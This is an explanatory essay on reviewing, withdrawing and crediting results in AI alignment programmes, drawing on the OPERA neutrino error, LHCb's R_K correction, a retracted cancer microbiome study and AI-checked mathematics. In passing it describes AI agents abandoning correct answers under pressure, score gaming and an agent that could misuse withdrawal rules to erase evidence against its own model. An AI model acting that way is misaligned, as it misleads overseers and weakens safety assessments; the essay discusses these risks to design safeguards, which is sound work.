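Many outside physicists suspected that the long proton pulses had caused a timing error. In October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses of only 3 nanoseconds, separated by 524 nanoseconds, so that OPERA could match each neutrino with its own pulse. The team selected 20 neutrinos, which arrived about 62 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

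The repeat showed that an error in the statistical method was very unlikely. But OPERA had timed the neutrinos in both runs with the same badly connected fibre and fast clock. Strassler points out that the team was also unlucky. If the neutrinos in the first run had been spread evenly over the clock's cycle, the clock error would have averaged 37 nanoseconds, and the first result might have been about half as large as the second. The physicists would then have known in November that something was wrong.

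ICARUS recorded seven neutrinos from the same short pulses. It used the same GPS link to CERN, but had a separate fibre to its underground hall and its own electronics. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, March 2012) reported that the neutrinos arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than expected at the speed of light, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0. An error in anything the two experiments shared would have affected both, so this result pointed to a fault in OPERA's own equipment. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reported that ICARUS timed 25 more neutrinos in May and measured an arrival time within 0.1 nanoseconds of that expected at the speed of light, with a systematic uncertainty of 2.4.

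Data from a third detector, LVD, showed how long the fibre had been loose. LVD is about 160 metres from OPERA, and a muon from space occasionally passes almost horizontally through a thin part of the mountain and crosses both detectors. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) compared the two detectors' recorded times for 306 such muons. The difference jumped by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds around August 2008 and returned to about its earlier value after OPERA's physicists reconnected the fibre in December 2011. The fault had therefore affected all the data behind the first announcement.

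This comparison did not depend on CERN, the neutrinos or the distance between the laboratories. By the end of 2010 the detectors had already recorded 190 of the muons, some before the jump and some after it, so OPERA could probably have found the problem months before announcing anything. Strassler calls it a puzzle that nobody made the comparison earlier.

With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the uncertainty.

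### Who wanted to wait

Some of OPERA's members had asked for more time. According to Physics World's *'Tension' emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011), discussions in early September became heated, and the collaboration voted on a proposal by its spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, to post the paper online and present it at seminars before sending it to a journal. A majority agreed, but several of the roughly 30 group leaders were opposed. Each member then decided whether to sign the paper.

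Between 10 and 15 people probably refused to sign in September, but contemporary reports conflict on how many still refused in November. Physics World counted about 10 senior members out of 170 people. The Manitoban's *Up to speed* gives a total of 15, and reports that four of them signed the November version while four other members withdrew their names, which would leave the total unchanged. But Dario Autiero, the physics coordinator, told Reich, in *Neutrino Experiment Replicates Faster-Than-Light Finding*, that most of those who had refused had now signed. Ereditato said "They all signed" to Overbye (2011), in *Scientists Report Second Sighting of Faster-Than-Light Neutrinos*.

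The dissenters particularly wanted an independent repeat of the statistical analysis and a timing of the neutrinos with a part of the detector that registers electric charge instead of light. Other groups in OPERA completed the repeat analysis before the November paper. Neither check was certain to reveal the fault. The charge signals depended on the same master clock, so they would also have been wrong by 73 nanoseconds. But the second check required measuring cables carefully, which might have led someone to the fibre.

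The dissenters were therefore right to ask for a delay even though they did not know what was wrong. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and had not signed, gave a good general reason for waiting: "There are so many things that people outside can't check."

Hagner signed in November, after the repeat, but still wanted the second check. A signature shows only whether a member accepts the paper, so it can't record that a signer wants another check.

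### The leaks and the votes

Autiero later said that rumours on blogs had made it impossible to hide the result any longer. The team found the fibre problem in early December and reconnected the fibre within about a week, but the public learned of it only through a leak in late February, when ScienceNOW reported it and OPERA confirmed two possible errors. The team had spent part of that time working out how long the faults had existed and whether they explained the result.

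In late March, OPERA's board held votes of no confidence in Ereditato and Autiero, with one vote per member institution. An unnamed OPERA member gave the count as 16 to 13 against the pair, with several abstentions (Cold Facts, *Leaders of faster-than-light experiment step down*, 2012). That was 55% of the votes cast, short of the two thirds required to remove them, but both had resigned by 30 March.

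Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group and had refused to sign in September, said that anyone could make technical errors but that OPERA should have tested more and presented the result as preliminary. Autiero did not want the resignations to look like a punishment for experimental errors. His concern was reasonable, since people who expect punishment for mistakes may be slower to report them.

### Was it right to publish?

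Ereditato argued in his defence that scientists must publish even uncomfortable findings so that others can scrutinize them. In Nautilus' *The Data That Threatened to Break Physics*, he describes checking the experiment from spring until September and argues that physicists who accept only reasonable results will never discover anything unexpected. OPERA had called its finding an "anomaly" rather than a discovery.

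The announcement helped, because CERN prepared the short pulses within weeks and ICARUS used them to contradict OPERA's result. The OPERA team also could not stop CERN's beam, so some checks may have had to wait for the winter shutdown, when the team measured the fibre.

But Strassler notes that outsiders could suggest only high-level problems, such as a mistake in the statistics or in applying relativity, and that OPERA spent the autumn on such questions. Nobody outside could have guessed that a connector was not screwed in. Strassler argues that physicists who suspect a radical discovery should list every component that could affect the measurement and check each one in several ways before announcing the result. The critics have the better argument, because only members could inspect the part of the experiment where the fault was. Ereditato later said that those who had voted against the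 announcement "were right, eventually".

Cautious wording also has limits. Many newspapers left out the team's caveats in September. In November, Ereditato told Overbye that the team was "convinced", but that this was "not enough in science".

### Channels for dissent

OPERA's members had several ways to disagree, and other collaborations have additional ones. Some are written rules, while others are customs or one-time decisions.

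| Channel | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting on a draft | Written procedure at CMS, ATLAS and ALICE | Can change a paper before release; the authors of CMS's three-boson paper answered every comment |
| Voting on release | OPERA voted after heated discussion; the muon g-2 collaboration required unanimity to unblind | A majority can overrule dissenters, while unanimity gives each voter a veto |
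| Refusing to sign | OPERA left this to each member in 2011 | Shows that someone disagrees, but not why |
| Removing leaders through a board | Written rule at OPERA, with a two-thirds threshold | Acts on people, usually after the damage |
| Publishing a minority statement | No such step in the review procedures that CMS, ATLAS and ALICE describe | Would give readers the dissenters' reasons |

The last channel would have helped OPERA's readers most, because the September paper did not mention that some group leaders thought the timing needed another check. Journalists reported this two weeks later.

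### Do agents hold their ground?

When Hagner and Stanco refused to sign the OPERA paper, they risked missing credit for what could have been one of the greatest discoveries in physics, so their colleagues had reason to take their doubts seriously. An agent loses nothing by objecting or by agreeing. Its training may also push it toward agreement, since people tend to prefer answers that support their own views.

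Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) measured how often a confident challenge changes a model's answer in *SycEval*. They asked three chat models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of all cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15%. Challenges that included a citation were the most likely to make the models abandon a right answer.

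Those challenges came from a simulated user, but agents also influence one another. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that models' accuracy sometimes fell as they debated their answers over several rounds, even when strong models outnumbered weak ones. This happened because models often gave up correct answers instead of challenging a peer's faulty reasoning.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) examined teams in which one agent knew more than the others. The teams did as much as 37.6% worse than their expert alone, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams compromised more. Compromising also gave them some protection against a member trying to mislead them, so training agents simply to be stubborn would weaken that protection.

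These experiments used questions with known answers, and newer models may be harder to sway. But an alignment programme should not take agreement after a discussion as evidence that every agent found the result convincing.

### Keeping verdicts separate

The simplest remedy is to stop reviewers from seeing one another's verdicts until each has recorded its own. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a fault. The chance that at least one objects is

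1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Now suppose that they report in turn, and that a reviewer who has seen only approvals suppresses half of its objections. The first still objects 50% of the time, but the second and third each object only 25% of the time if nobody has objected before them. The chance of an objection falls to

1 − 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 72%

Having reviewers record separate verdicts takes almost no extra work, and *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) suggests that skipping the discussion loses little. On seven benchmarks, a simple majority vote accounted for most of the improvement that researchers had credited to debate. Reviewers could still discuss a result after recording their verdicts. If one then dropped an objection, the log would contain both the objection and the argument that changed the reviewer's mind.

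Separating reviewers does not help if they are copies with the same blind spot. An organization also should not adopt the majority verdict automatically, since the majority at OPERA was wrong.

### Assigning an opponent

An organization can instead order one agent to argue against each result. This guarantees an objection, but the objection carries little information because an agent that must find fault will also object to sound work.

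A more useful assignment would be to look for the test that could prove the result wrong with the least work. For OPERA, the opponent might have listed every step between a neutrino's arrival and the final number, and the date someone last checked each one. The fibre would have stood out because its last measurement was four years old. An agent could make the same kind of list for an alignment experiment, covering the scoring code, the grader, the test data and the model version.

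Expected results most need someone to argue against them, because other people are less likely to look for mistakes. OPERA's claim that neutrinos travelled faster than light was so shocking that thousands of physicists looked for an error. The experiment's fast clock had partly cancelled the fibre error. If the clock had run faster still, it could have cancelled that error completely. The neutrinos would then have appeared to travel at the speed of light, and hardly anyone would have questioned the measurement. If an alignment test wrongly indicates that a model is safe, the result may look just as ordinary, especially to a company that hoped for it.

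### Leaving objections on record

A third option is to record each objection and keep it open until someone answers it. The entry could state what the objector doubts, what evidence would settle the doubt, who has replied, and whether the objector accepts the reply. A reviewer, not the authors, should close each objection, as in the CLAS proposal.

With a record of this kind, Hagner could have signed the paper in November while leaving one objection open, "timing not yet checked with another part of the detector", and readers would have seen both the signature and the objection. Open objections should stay attached to a result wherever people use it, including in an overall safety assessment. The record would then serve as a minority statement, which matters more for agents than for physicists because agents cannot go to a journalist.

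An agent may also drop an objection just because the author sounds sure. When an objector accepts a reply, a fresh agent from a different company could read the objection and the reply without being told that the objector accepted it. If the fresh agent thinks the reply is inadequate, the objection should stay open.

### When a person should decide

Some objections will remain after the agents have run every reasonable test. An alignment programme should send these to a person, as JFC's arbiter can, rather than let the agents vote, because most of the agents would be copies of one another.

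The person should come from outside the team that produced the result and have the authority to delay it. OPERA's leaders had to judge a dispute about their own announcement while rumours were spreading and journalists were waiting. A company about to release a model would be under comparable pressure, so it should decide beforehand what happens if a dispute is still open at the deadline. If the disputed result is evidence that a model is safe, the company should by default leave it out of the assessment. If the dispute is about an urgent repair to a deployed model, it may be better to make the repair and publish the objection at the same time.

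### The cost of false objections

If any objection can stop a result, false ones will soon overwhelm the people who have to settle them. Take the organization from the earlier example, whose agents produce 240 results a day, and suppose that 12 of these have a serious fault. Each reviewer catches 80% of the faulty results and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones. If reviewers err independently, the outcome depends heavily on the rule:

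| Rule for holding a result | Faulty results held, of 12 | Sound results held, of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer objects | 9.6 | 23 |
| Any of three reviewers objects | 11.9 | 62 |
| At least two of three object | 10.8 | 6 |

Requiring two objections to hold a result looks like the best tradeoff. It holds more of the faulty results than a single reviewer would, and far fewer of the sound ones. But it also means that one reviewer alone can never hold a result, even after noticing something the others could not. Letting any reviewer hold a result catches about one more faulty result a day than the two-objection rule, but delays 56 more sound ones.

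A programme can avoid much of this burden by not letting every objection delay a result. A single objection would automatically start the test that the objector proposed, which other agents could often finish within hours. Only objections that survived the test would go to a person. If the objector could not name a test, as may happen with a vague but well-founded doubt, the objection would stay attached to the result but block it only if someone wanted to use it in a safety assessment.

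The programme should score reviewers on both false objections and missed errors, using results known to be sound and results with planted errors. An agent penalized in training only for false objections can avoid every penalty by staying silent, and one rewarded only for objecting will object to everything. Reviewers who raise many false alarms could lose the power to delay ordinary results, but their objections should stay on record, because an agent that is usually wrong may still be the only one to notice a real error.

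## Correcting and withdrawing results that turn out wrong

Some wrong results will get past every reviewer, and other researchers may build on them before anyone notices. Somebody then has to find the cause, work out what else it affects, and tell the people who relied on the result. The LHCb collaboration did this itself, but in a well-known case from cancer research, outsiders had to do it.

### Impostors at LHCb

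According to the standard model, electrons and muons behave alike apart from the effects of their different masses. LHCb tested this with a rare decay of the B meson, an unstable particle that contains a heavy "beauty" quark. The B meson sometimes turns into a kaon and either two muons or two electrons. The physicists measured

R_K = rate of decays with muons / rate of decays with electrons

which theory puts within about 1% of 1. In 2021 they found a value of 0.846, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.04 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.012, as Lancierini (2021) reported in *Updated measurement of R_K at LHCb*. The decays with muons seemed to be about 15% rarer than those with electrons, at a significance of 3.1 sigma. This was short of a discovery, but it fitted a pattern of earlier deviations, and theorists proposed various new particles to explain it.

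The effect disappeared in December 2022, when *Test of lepton universality in b→sℓ⁺ℓ⁻ decays* (LHCb collaboration, 2022) reported a new value from the same years of collisions as before. The new value was 0.949, with a total uncertainty of about 0.05, which agrees with theory.

The error arose because the detector occasionally misidentifies a pion or a kaon as an electron. If this happens twice in the same event, a common decay of the B meson into pions and kaons looks like the rare decay into electrons, as the Swiss university EPFL explains in *Lepton universality restored*. These misidentified decays form a small peak in the same mass range as the real signal, according to *The LHCb Experiment* (2026), so they are easy to count as signal. Counting them makes electron decays look too common and R_K too low.

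LHCb's physicists knew that such mistakes occurred. They had simulated many of the decays that could cause them, and each contributed little compared with the statistical uncertainty. But B mesons can decay into pions and kaons in many ways, some of them poorly understood, so the combined contribution was not necessarily small.

The new team measured the total from real data instead. It collected events in which the supposed electrons had failed the usual identification test, most of which were impostors, and corrected for the few genuine decays among them. It then used measured error rates to calculate how many similar impostors would have passed the test. The team also made the test itself stricter. The stricter test raised R_K by 0.064, and accounting for the remaining impostors raised it by another 0.038:

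0.846 + 0.064 + 0.038 = 0.948

The two changes explain nearly all of the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the analyses used largely the same data and random scatter would make their results differ by only about 0.033, according to *b→sℓℓ and Lepton Universality at LHCb* (2023). The difference was also more than eight times the systematic uncertainty stated in 2021.

LHCb had a good check on its method, but it did not reveal the fault. Before calculating R_K, the physicists compared muons and electrons in a much more common decay. Other experiments had already shown that the two appear equally often there to within 0.4%, as the collaboration notes in its longer account, *Measurement of lepton universality parameters* (2022). The comparison gave the expected result both times, probably because a few particles mistaken for electrons make no visible difference among so many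 real ones. An alignment test that works on common behaviour could fail on rare behaviour for the same reason.

LHCb gave a specific cause and a size for each change, and other physicists could examine both. This helps answer a sceptic who might worry that the correction moved the result toward the theory, the direction in which physicists' expectations would push it.

CERN notes that LHCb had essentially no competitors in measuring these decays, so no second experiment could contradict it as ICARUS had contradicted OPERA. Physicists at seven institutes corrected the result through a broader analysis that took five years, which means they began it well before the 2021 announcement.

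### Microbes that were not there

In 2020, *Nature* published a study of microbial DNA in samples from 33 types of cancer. The researchers reported that each type had its own mix of microbes, and they trained programs that could tell the cancers apart almost perfectly. They also found traces of microbial DNA in patients' blood, which suggested a new way to diagnose cancer.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and found two basic faults. The first was that the software had counted millions of human DNA sequences as bacterial. A tumour sample contains mostly human DNA, so researchers remove the sequences that match the human genome and compare the rest with a database of microbial genomes. Some human sequences remained after the first step, and they matched bacterial genomes in the database that were unfinished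 drafts contaminated with human DNA. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* later recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples with a cleaner database and found that many of the original counts had been more than 1,000 times too high.

The second fault came from a step meant to clean the data. The researchers had mathematically transformed the counts to remove differences in how laboratories processed samples, but the transformation added differences between cancer types that were not in the raw data. Suppose a microbe was absent from every sample, so all its raw counts were zero. After the transformation, every kidney sample might have the value 1.3 and every lung sample 1.7. A program could then tell the two cancers apart perfectly using only that microbe's values. Testing the program on held-out samples would not reveal the problem if they had gone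 through the same transformation. An agent that cleaned the conversations of treated and untreated models separately could make the same mistake.

The original researchers defended their findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They argued that the signals persisted across many changes of method, and that another group had confirmed their conclusions in a separate, carefully decontaminated set of samples. Separate samples can be good evidence that some tumours contain distinctive microbes, but they can't correct counts that were wrong by a factor of 1,000. *Nature* retracted the original paper in 2024.

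By then other researchers had downloaded the faulty counts and published at least a dozen studies based on them. Retracting the first paper had no automatic effect on those studies. One paper on prognosis and drug response, which built on the same framework, was retracted only in 2025, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*.

LHCb took 21 months to correct its result, and it published an explanation and a replacement value with the correction. About three years passed before the reanalysis of the cancer study appeared, and the study's authors then disputed the criticism. Gihawi and colleagues could publish their objections only because the data were open, and they could not withdraw the paper themselves. When an AI company keeps its alignment results and data private, any correction has to come from the company or from assessors it has let in.

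### Rechecking 15,000 pages

Agents can also recheck an entire literature before anyone suspects that a particular result is wrong. The largest example so far comes from mathematics. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that a list of these building blocks is complete. Their proof fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

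In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a fully computer-checked version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its staff directed dozens of agents, which spent 24 days rewriting the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of the errors they found as minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record needed more attention. The most serious was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents' version proves that theorem a different way, so the classification still holds.

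Smaller checks can be useful too. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five mistakes were real. Nobody knows how many it missed. Mathematicians seldom correct such errors in print, and knowledge of them "lives in the folklore of the community", so an agent that has read only the published papers will not know about them.

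AI agents' results also need to be corrected or withdrawn when they turn out wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. It withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (金融界, 2026). OpenAI could identify the affected manuscripts quickly, partly because it held all 722 and the dependence was explicit.

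### What a proof checker cannot check

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, and a computer check would have caught a sign error in a proof. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes a given formal statement, so people still have to decide whether that statement means what they think it does.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Under the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempt to prove it. In the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the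 final statement means. As of November 2026, the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups among them.

Nobody can write down a formal statement of most alignment claims. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as in proving a theorem. "This training method makes the model more honest" is a claim about how a system will behave in untested situations, not a consequence of definitions, and it depends on what people mean by "honest". Even the parts of alignment research that look crisp involve many judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation.

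A proof checker would not have caught LHCb's 2021 error either. The physicists had underestimated how often their detector made a certain mistake, so their answer would have been wrong even if every step of the calculation had been valid.

Agents can still recheck much of the work by rerunning old code, comparing a paper's claims with its logs, and looking for a known fault in every program that might contain it. This would catch many ordinary mistakes and leave human reviewers more time for questions that require judgement.

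### A procedure for withdrawal

An alignment programme could handle a suspected error in six steps:

1. **Stop relying on the result.** Mark it as suspended wherever it appears, including in any safety assessment. This should happen as soon as someone has a credible reason for doubt, before anyone knows the cause.
2. **Trace the cause.** Keep looking until the known faults account for the whole error, as the two changes at LHCb did. If they explain only half of it, there is probably another fault.
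3. **List what depended on the result.** Include studies that reused its data, code or conclusions. A list of citations is a poor substitute for provenance records, since researchers often cite work they do not rely on and may reuse a tool without citing it.
4. **Rerun the affected work.** Include the results that everyone liked. If people recheck only the unwelcome ones, the errors that remain will favour whatever they hoped to find.
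5. **Publish the correction.** Give the old value, the new value, the cause and the list of affected studies. Mathematicians have done this at least once. Bernstein, in *Proof errors*, cites a 2018 paper that disproved a result from 1970 and summarized which later papers the flaw affected.
6. **Change the review.** Plant the same kind of error in other work to see whether reviewers now catch it.

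### Forty studies and one faulty test

A hypothetical research programme has used the same honesty test in 40 studies. The test asks a model questions it can answer correctly, and scoring code counts its honest replies. An agent reusing the code notices that it counts a refusal to answer as an honest reply. Any training method that taught models to refuse awkward questions would have seemed to make them more honest.

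The programme suspends the test and marks all 40 studies. Twelve of them rest on this test alone, while the other 28 also have evidence from a second test. Suppose the provenance records show that in six of those 28, the second test used the same scoring program as the first. Those six have no sound support either, which brings the total without it to 18. Suppose also that nine further studies never used the test but started from a conclusion of one of the 18, for instance by adopting its training method.

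| Studies | Number | What the programme does |
|---|---|---|
| Rest on the faulty test alone | 12 | Bars anyone from citing them until agents have rerun them |
| Have a second test with the same fault | 6 | Treats them like the 12 |
| Have a second test without the fault | 22 | Checks whether each conclusion holds without the faulty test |
| Built on one of the 18 unsupported studies | 9 | Suspends the parts that depend on it |

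A search for papers that used the test would have found 40 studies. The programme has to examine 49.

Rerunning them may be fairly easy. If the agents saved the models' replies, they can correct the scoring program and score the old replies again within minutes. This is enough when the test only measured a finished model. It is not enough when agents used the score to choose among methods, because the fault will have steered their search, and a better method may be among those they discarded. Suppose this applies to seven of the 18 studies, which then need a new search. In Anthropic's August study, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each failure at about $4 an hour, or

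5 × 48 × $4 = $960

so seven new searches would cost about $6,700. Human review would be the larger expense. With three reviewers spending two working days on each of the 18 studies, it would take 108 working days. The programme should therefore begin with the studies that a safety assessment cites.

The programme should also immediately recalculate the assessment without the 18 studies. If the assessment no longer supports releasing the model, the programme has to suspend that conclusion too. Once the reruns finish, it can restore the studies that hold up, correct those whose numbers changed, and withdraw those whose conclusions failed.

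The programme could change its review by running every honesty test on a model that refuses every question. A test that rates this model as highly honest has the fault. This check would have taken a few minutes before the first study.

### Who may withdraw a result

The agent that produced a result can't take responsibility for withdrawing it, because its session has ended and a new copy of the same model won't remember the work. Each result therefore needs a lasting owner, either a person or a permanent office.

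Suspending a result and withdrawing it call for different rules. Any agent, employee or outside assessor should be able to suspend a reassuring result by giving a specific reason, since a mistaken suspension mainly causes delay. As with an unresolved objection, a person outside the team should then decide whether to restore the result or withdraw it for good.

Unlike other results, a finding that suggests danger should by default remain in force after a bug report until someone has shown that the bug accounts for it. Suppose a study finds that a model deceives its users, and an agent then reports a bug in the study. If the report automatically suspended the finding, the company could release the model during the suspension. An agent could also exploit the rule to remove evidence against its own model.

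Withdrawn results should stay readable, with the reason attached. Deleting them would hide the history of the error and not remove copies that other agents had saved. A future model may also be trained on the original paper but not the correction, so agents should check a current list of withdrawn results before they build on a result.

### After the model is released

LHCb's wrong value stood for 21 months, and the main harm was that theorists lost some time. A wrong safety assessment may do its harm before anyone corrects it, because alignment researchers have no safe way to learn from such failures. Fast development makes this worse, since a company that released a new model every four months would release five more before a correction as slow as LHCb's arrived.

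The error could also spread from one model to the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess its successor. If a faulty assessment lets a misaligned model through, that model then helps to assess the next one. To correct the error later, the company would have to recheck every assessment the misaligned model had contributed to, and it could not safely use that model to do so. If the company had published the model's weights, it could not recall the copies.

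The best time to look for errors is therefore just before release, when a delay still does little harm. A programme could list the few results its assessment most depends on and have agents from another company try to break them. It should also decide in advance which findings would force it to restrict or withdraw the model, and keep the previous model ready as a replacement. If the fault in the honesty test were found the day before a release, the company could wait for the reruns, but after the release it would have to choose between taking a product away from its users and leaving them with a model whose safety evidence had just lost 18 studies.

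## Assigning credit and responsibility

When a result turns out wrong, people need to know who is responsible for it, and in science they usually look at the list of authors. Universities and funders use the same list to decide whom to hire and support. The list works well for a paper by three people, but less well for one by 2,000. AI agents also raise the question of whether something that is not a person can be an author.

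### Why thousands of people sign

At CMS, members start signing papers one year after they join and stop one year after they leave. The delay makes sense because a physicist who calibrates part of the detector mostly improves papers that appear later.

ATLAS has similar rules. A newcomer qualifies as an author by completing a technical or service task, and people who leave stay on the author list for another year. All members sign every physics paper in alphabetical order. ATLAS (2020) justifies this by citing the long chain of work behind every result, and considers all its members "equal shareholders of the data".

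This rule also affects what people choose to work on. If only the analysts signed, a young physicist would have good reason to avoid calibration, and every result would be worse. In 2019 ATLAS considered letting small groups of members publish their own technical papers using its simulated data and analysis tools. After four months, the group studying the idea advised against it, fearing that members would turn from slow calibration work to quick work on new tools and would quarrel over who belonged on each author list.

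### The complaint about invisible work

The drawback is that people outside the collaboration can't tell what any one author did. In 2018 the European Committee for Future Accelerators (ECFA) contacted the leaders of 29 experiments about this. APPEC (2022), a report by a joint working group of European physics committees, quotes the finding that the ease of recognizing individuals goes through "some phase-transition" between medium-sized and large collaborations. ECFA then surveyed the whole field and published the results in ECFA (2018).

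The survey had 1,355 participants. *Recognition of individuals in large collaborations* (Gangler, 2022) summarizes the results as significant "unhappiness", particularly among early-career scientists in large collaborations. According to CERN Courier, participants disagreed about whether collaborations should publish their internal notes, but they wanted a new kind of public note for describing their own technical ideas. Unhappy people may have been more likely to answer, but ATLAS agreed that the problem was real.

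ATLAS had already tried several remedies. The internal note behind each paper names the people who did the analysis and describes what they contributed, and a database records every role a member has held. ATLAS gives prizes for doctoral theses and for outstanding technical work other than physics analysis. It also uses conference talks as a reward, since a speaker is more visible than one of 3,000 authors. A committee ranks possible speakers by their contributions, nominations and time since their last talk. To be eligible, a member must have done a minimum amount of technical work in the past three years.

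But ATLAS does not publish the internal notes. It worries that doing so would direct attention to the last step of the work, because that step is the easiest to document, and create "a two-tiered system of physicists". This is a reasonable objection to publishing only analysis notes. It applies less to a public record that also covers calibration and software, although somebody would have to maintain one. ATLAS also admits that it has trouble crediting technical work that fails or loses out to a rival design, because there is no finished product.

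### How genomics divides the credit

Genomics consortia often sign papers as a group too, but they tend to say more about who did what. The main ENCODE paper of 2012 lists the consortium as its author and groups the members under headings such as data production, analysis and writing. Many journals now ask for similar information through CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a standard list of 14 roles. One role, "validation", gives people credit for checking whether results can be reproduced.

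Geneticists also had to decide how to credit people who produce data that others analyse. Under the Bermuda rules, centres released their sequences daily, so a rival could download a centre's data and publish first. In January 2003, scientists, funders and journal editors met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, and agreed to divide the responsibilities. Funders would support the release of data from large projects that served the whole community. Producers would release their data immediately and publish an early description of the project, including the analyses they planned. Other scientists could use the data at once, but would cite the producers and let them publish the first overall analysis.

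The agreement depended on courtesy, since nothing technical stopped anyone from publishing early. It worked as well as it did because geneticists knew one another and reviewed one another's papers. An agent that searches thousands of datasets overnight may never see a request to delay publication unless the request is machine-readable. The organization running the agent would also have to enforce it.

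### Reward, trust and liability

A name on a paper has three uses, which rarely come apart when the author is a person:

| | For a physicist | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Jobs, grants and talks | Only what training and selection favour |
| Trust | The record of the person and the collaboration | The record of the model version |
| Liability for error | The signatories and their institutes | The people or organization that ran the agent and approved the result |

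An agent gains nothing from being credited as an author. Training and selection work more like rewards, because developers reinforce some kinds of behaviour and decide which models, instructions and methods to keep using. If developers favour whatever gets the highest score, then regardless of who is credited, they will encourage the score gaming seen in Anthropic's studies.

Trust in a result can reasonably rest on the record of the model version that produced it. Suppose independent checks confirm 45 of 50 randomly chosen results from one version. Its estimated success rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. A popular model might produce 50 analyses in an afternoon, more than most physicists lead in a career, so its record can build up quickly. But the record covers only similar tasks done with similar tools, and each new version needs its own. If one copy of a model misreads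 a statistical test, other copies have probably made the same mistake elsewhere, so the error also counts against their work.

Liability can't rest with the agent, because blaming it changes nothing. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance most publishers follow, refuses AI authors mainly because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". Naming one employee is not enough either, because someone who approves 240 results a day can't honestly answer for each of them. The company should answer for how it set up the agents and how much time it gave the reviewers, and each reviewer should answer for the decisions they had a real chance to consider.

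### Who signs a proof by an AI?

Scientists and companies have tried several ways of assigning credit in 2026. In February, four theoretical physicists released a paper that listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as an additional author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe in *What does generative AI mean for science?* In May, OpenAI released a paper on a famous geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, listing only "OpenAI" as the author. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck explained that the whole company had achieved the proof, and that it would be wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

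Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, agrees with Bubeck about this paper and compares it to ATLAS's paper announcing the Higgs boson. That paper also names only the collaboration in its author line, but it lists the nearly 3,000 members at the end. The post recommends that OpenAI do the same and name someone to handle legal questions. It also argues that once a company releases a model to the public, the model becomes a tool, and its makers no longer need to sign the work others do with it. As a reader pointed out under the post, Anthropic soon announced another solution to the same problem, with Claude as the author.

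Many mathematicians reject both practices. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". It asks authors to disclose the tools they used, to actively look for the earlier work behind a result, and to say so if they can't trace it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Not all signatories accept every point. In a comment beside his signature, the mathematician Geordie Williamson calls it "already (!) unrealistic" to allow only human authors.

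When OpenAI released ten more results in August, it replied that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent the proof's origin. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. In the Silicon Reckoner post *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris, one of the mathematicians behind the declaration, quotes a colleague's complaint that OpenAI was taking "all responsibility and no credit".

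Harris also points to the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, which require every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the content. The rules don't allow collective authorship, so "OpenAI" could not be listed as the author. They work badly for a proof that an AI found alone, because the AI cannot take responsibility for it and the staff who can may not have contributed enough to qualify as authors. OpenAI's separation of contribution from responsibility seems more accurate, provided that it names the responsible people.

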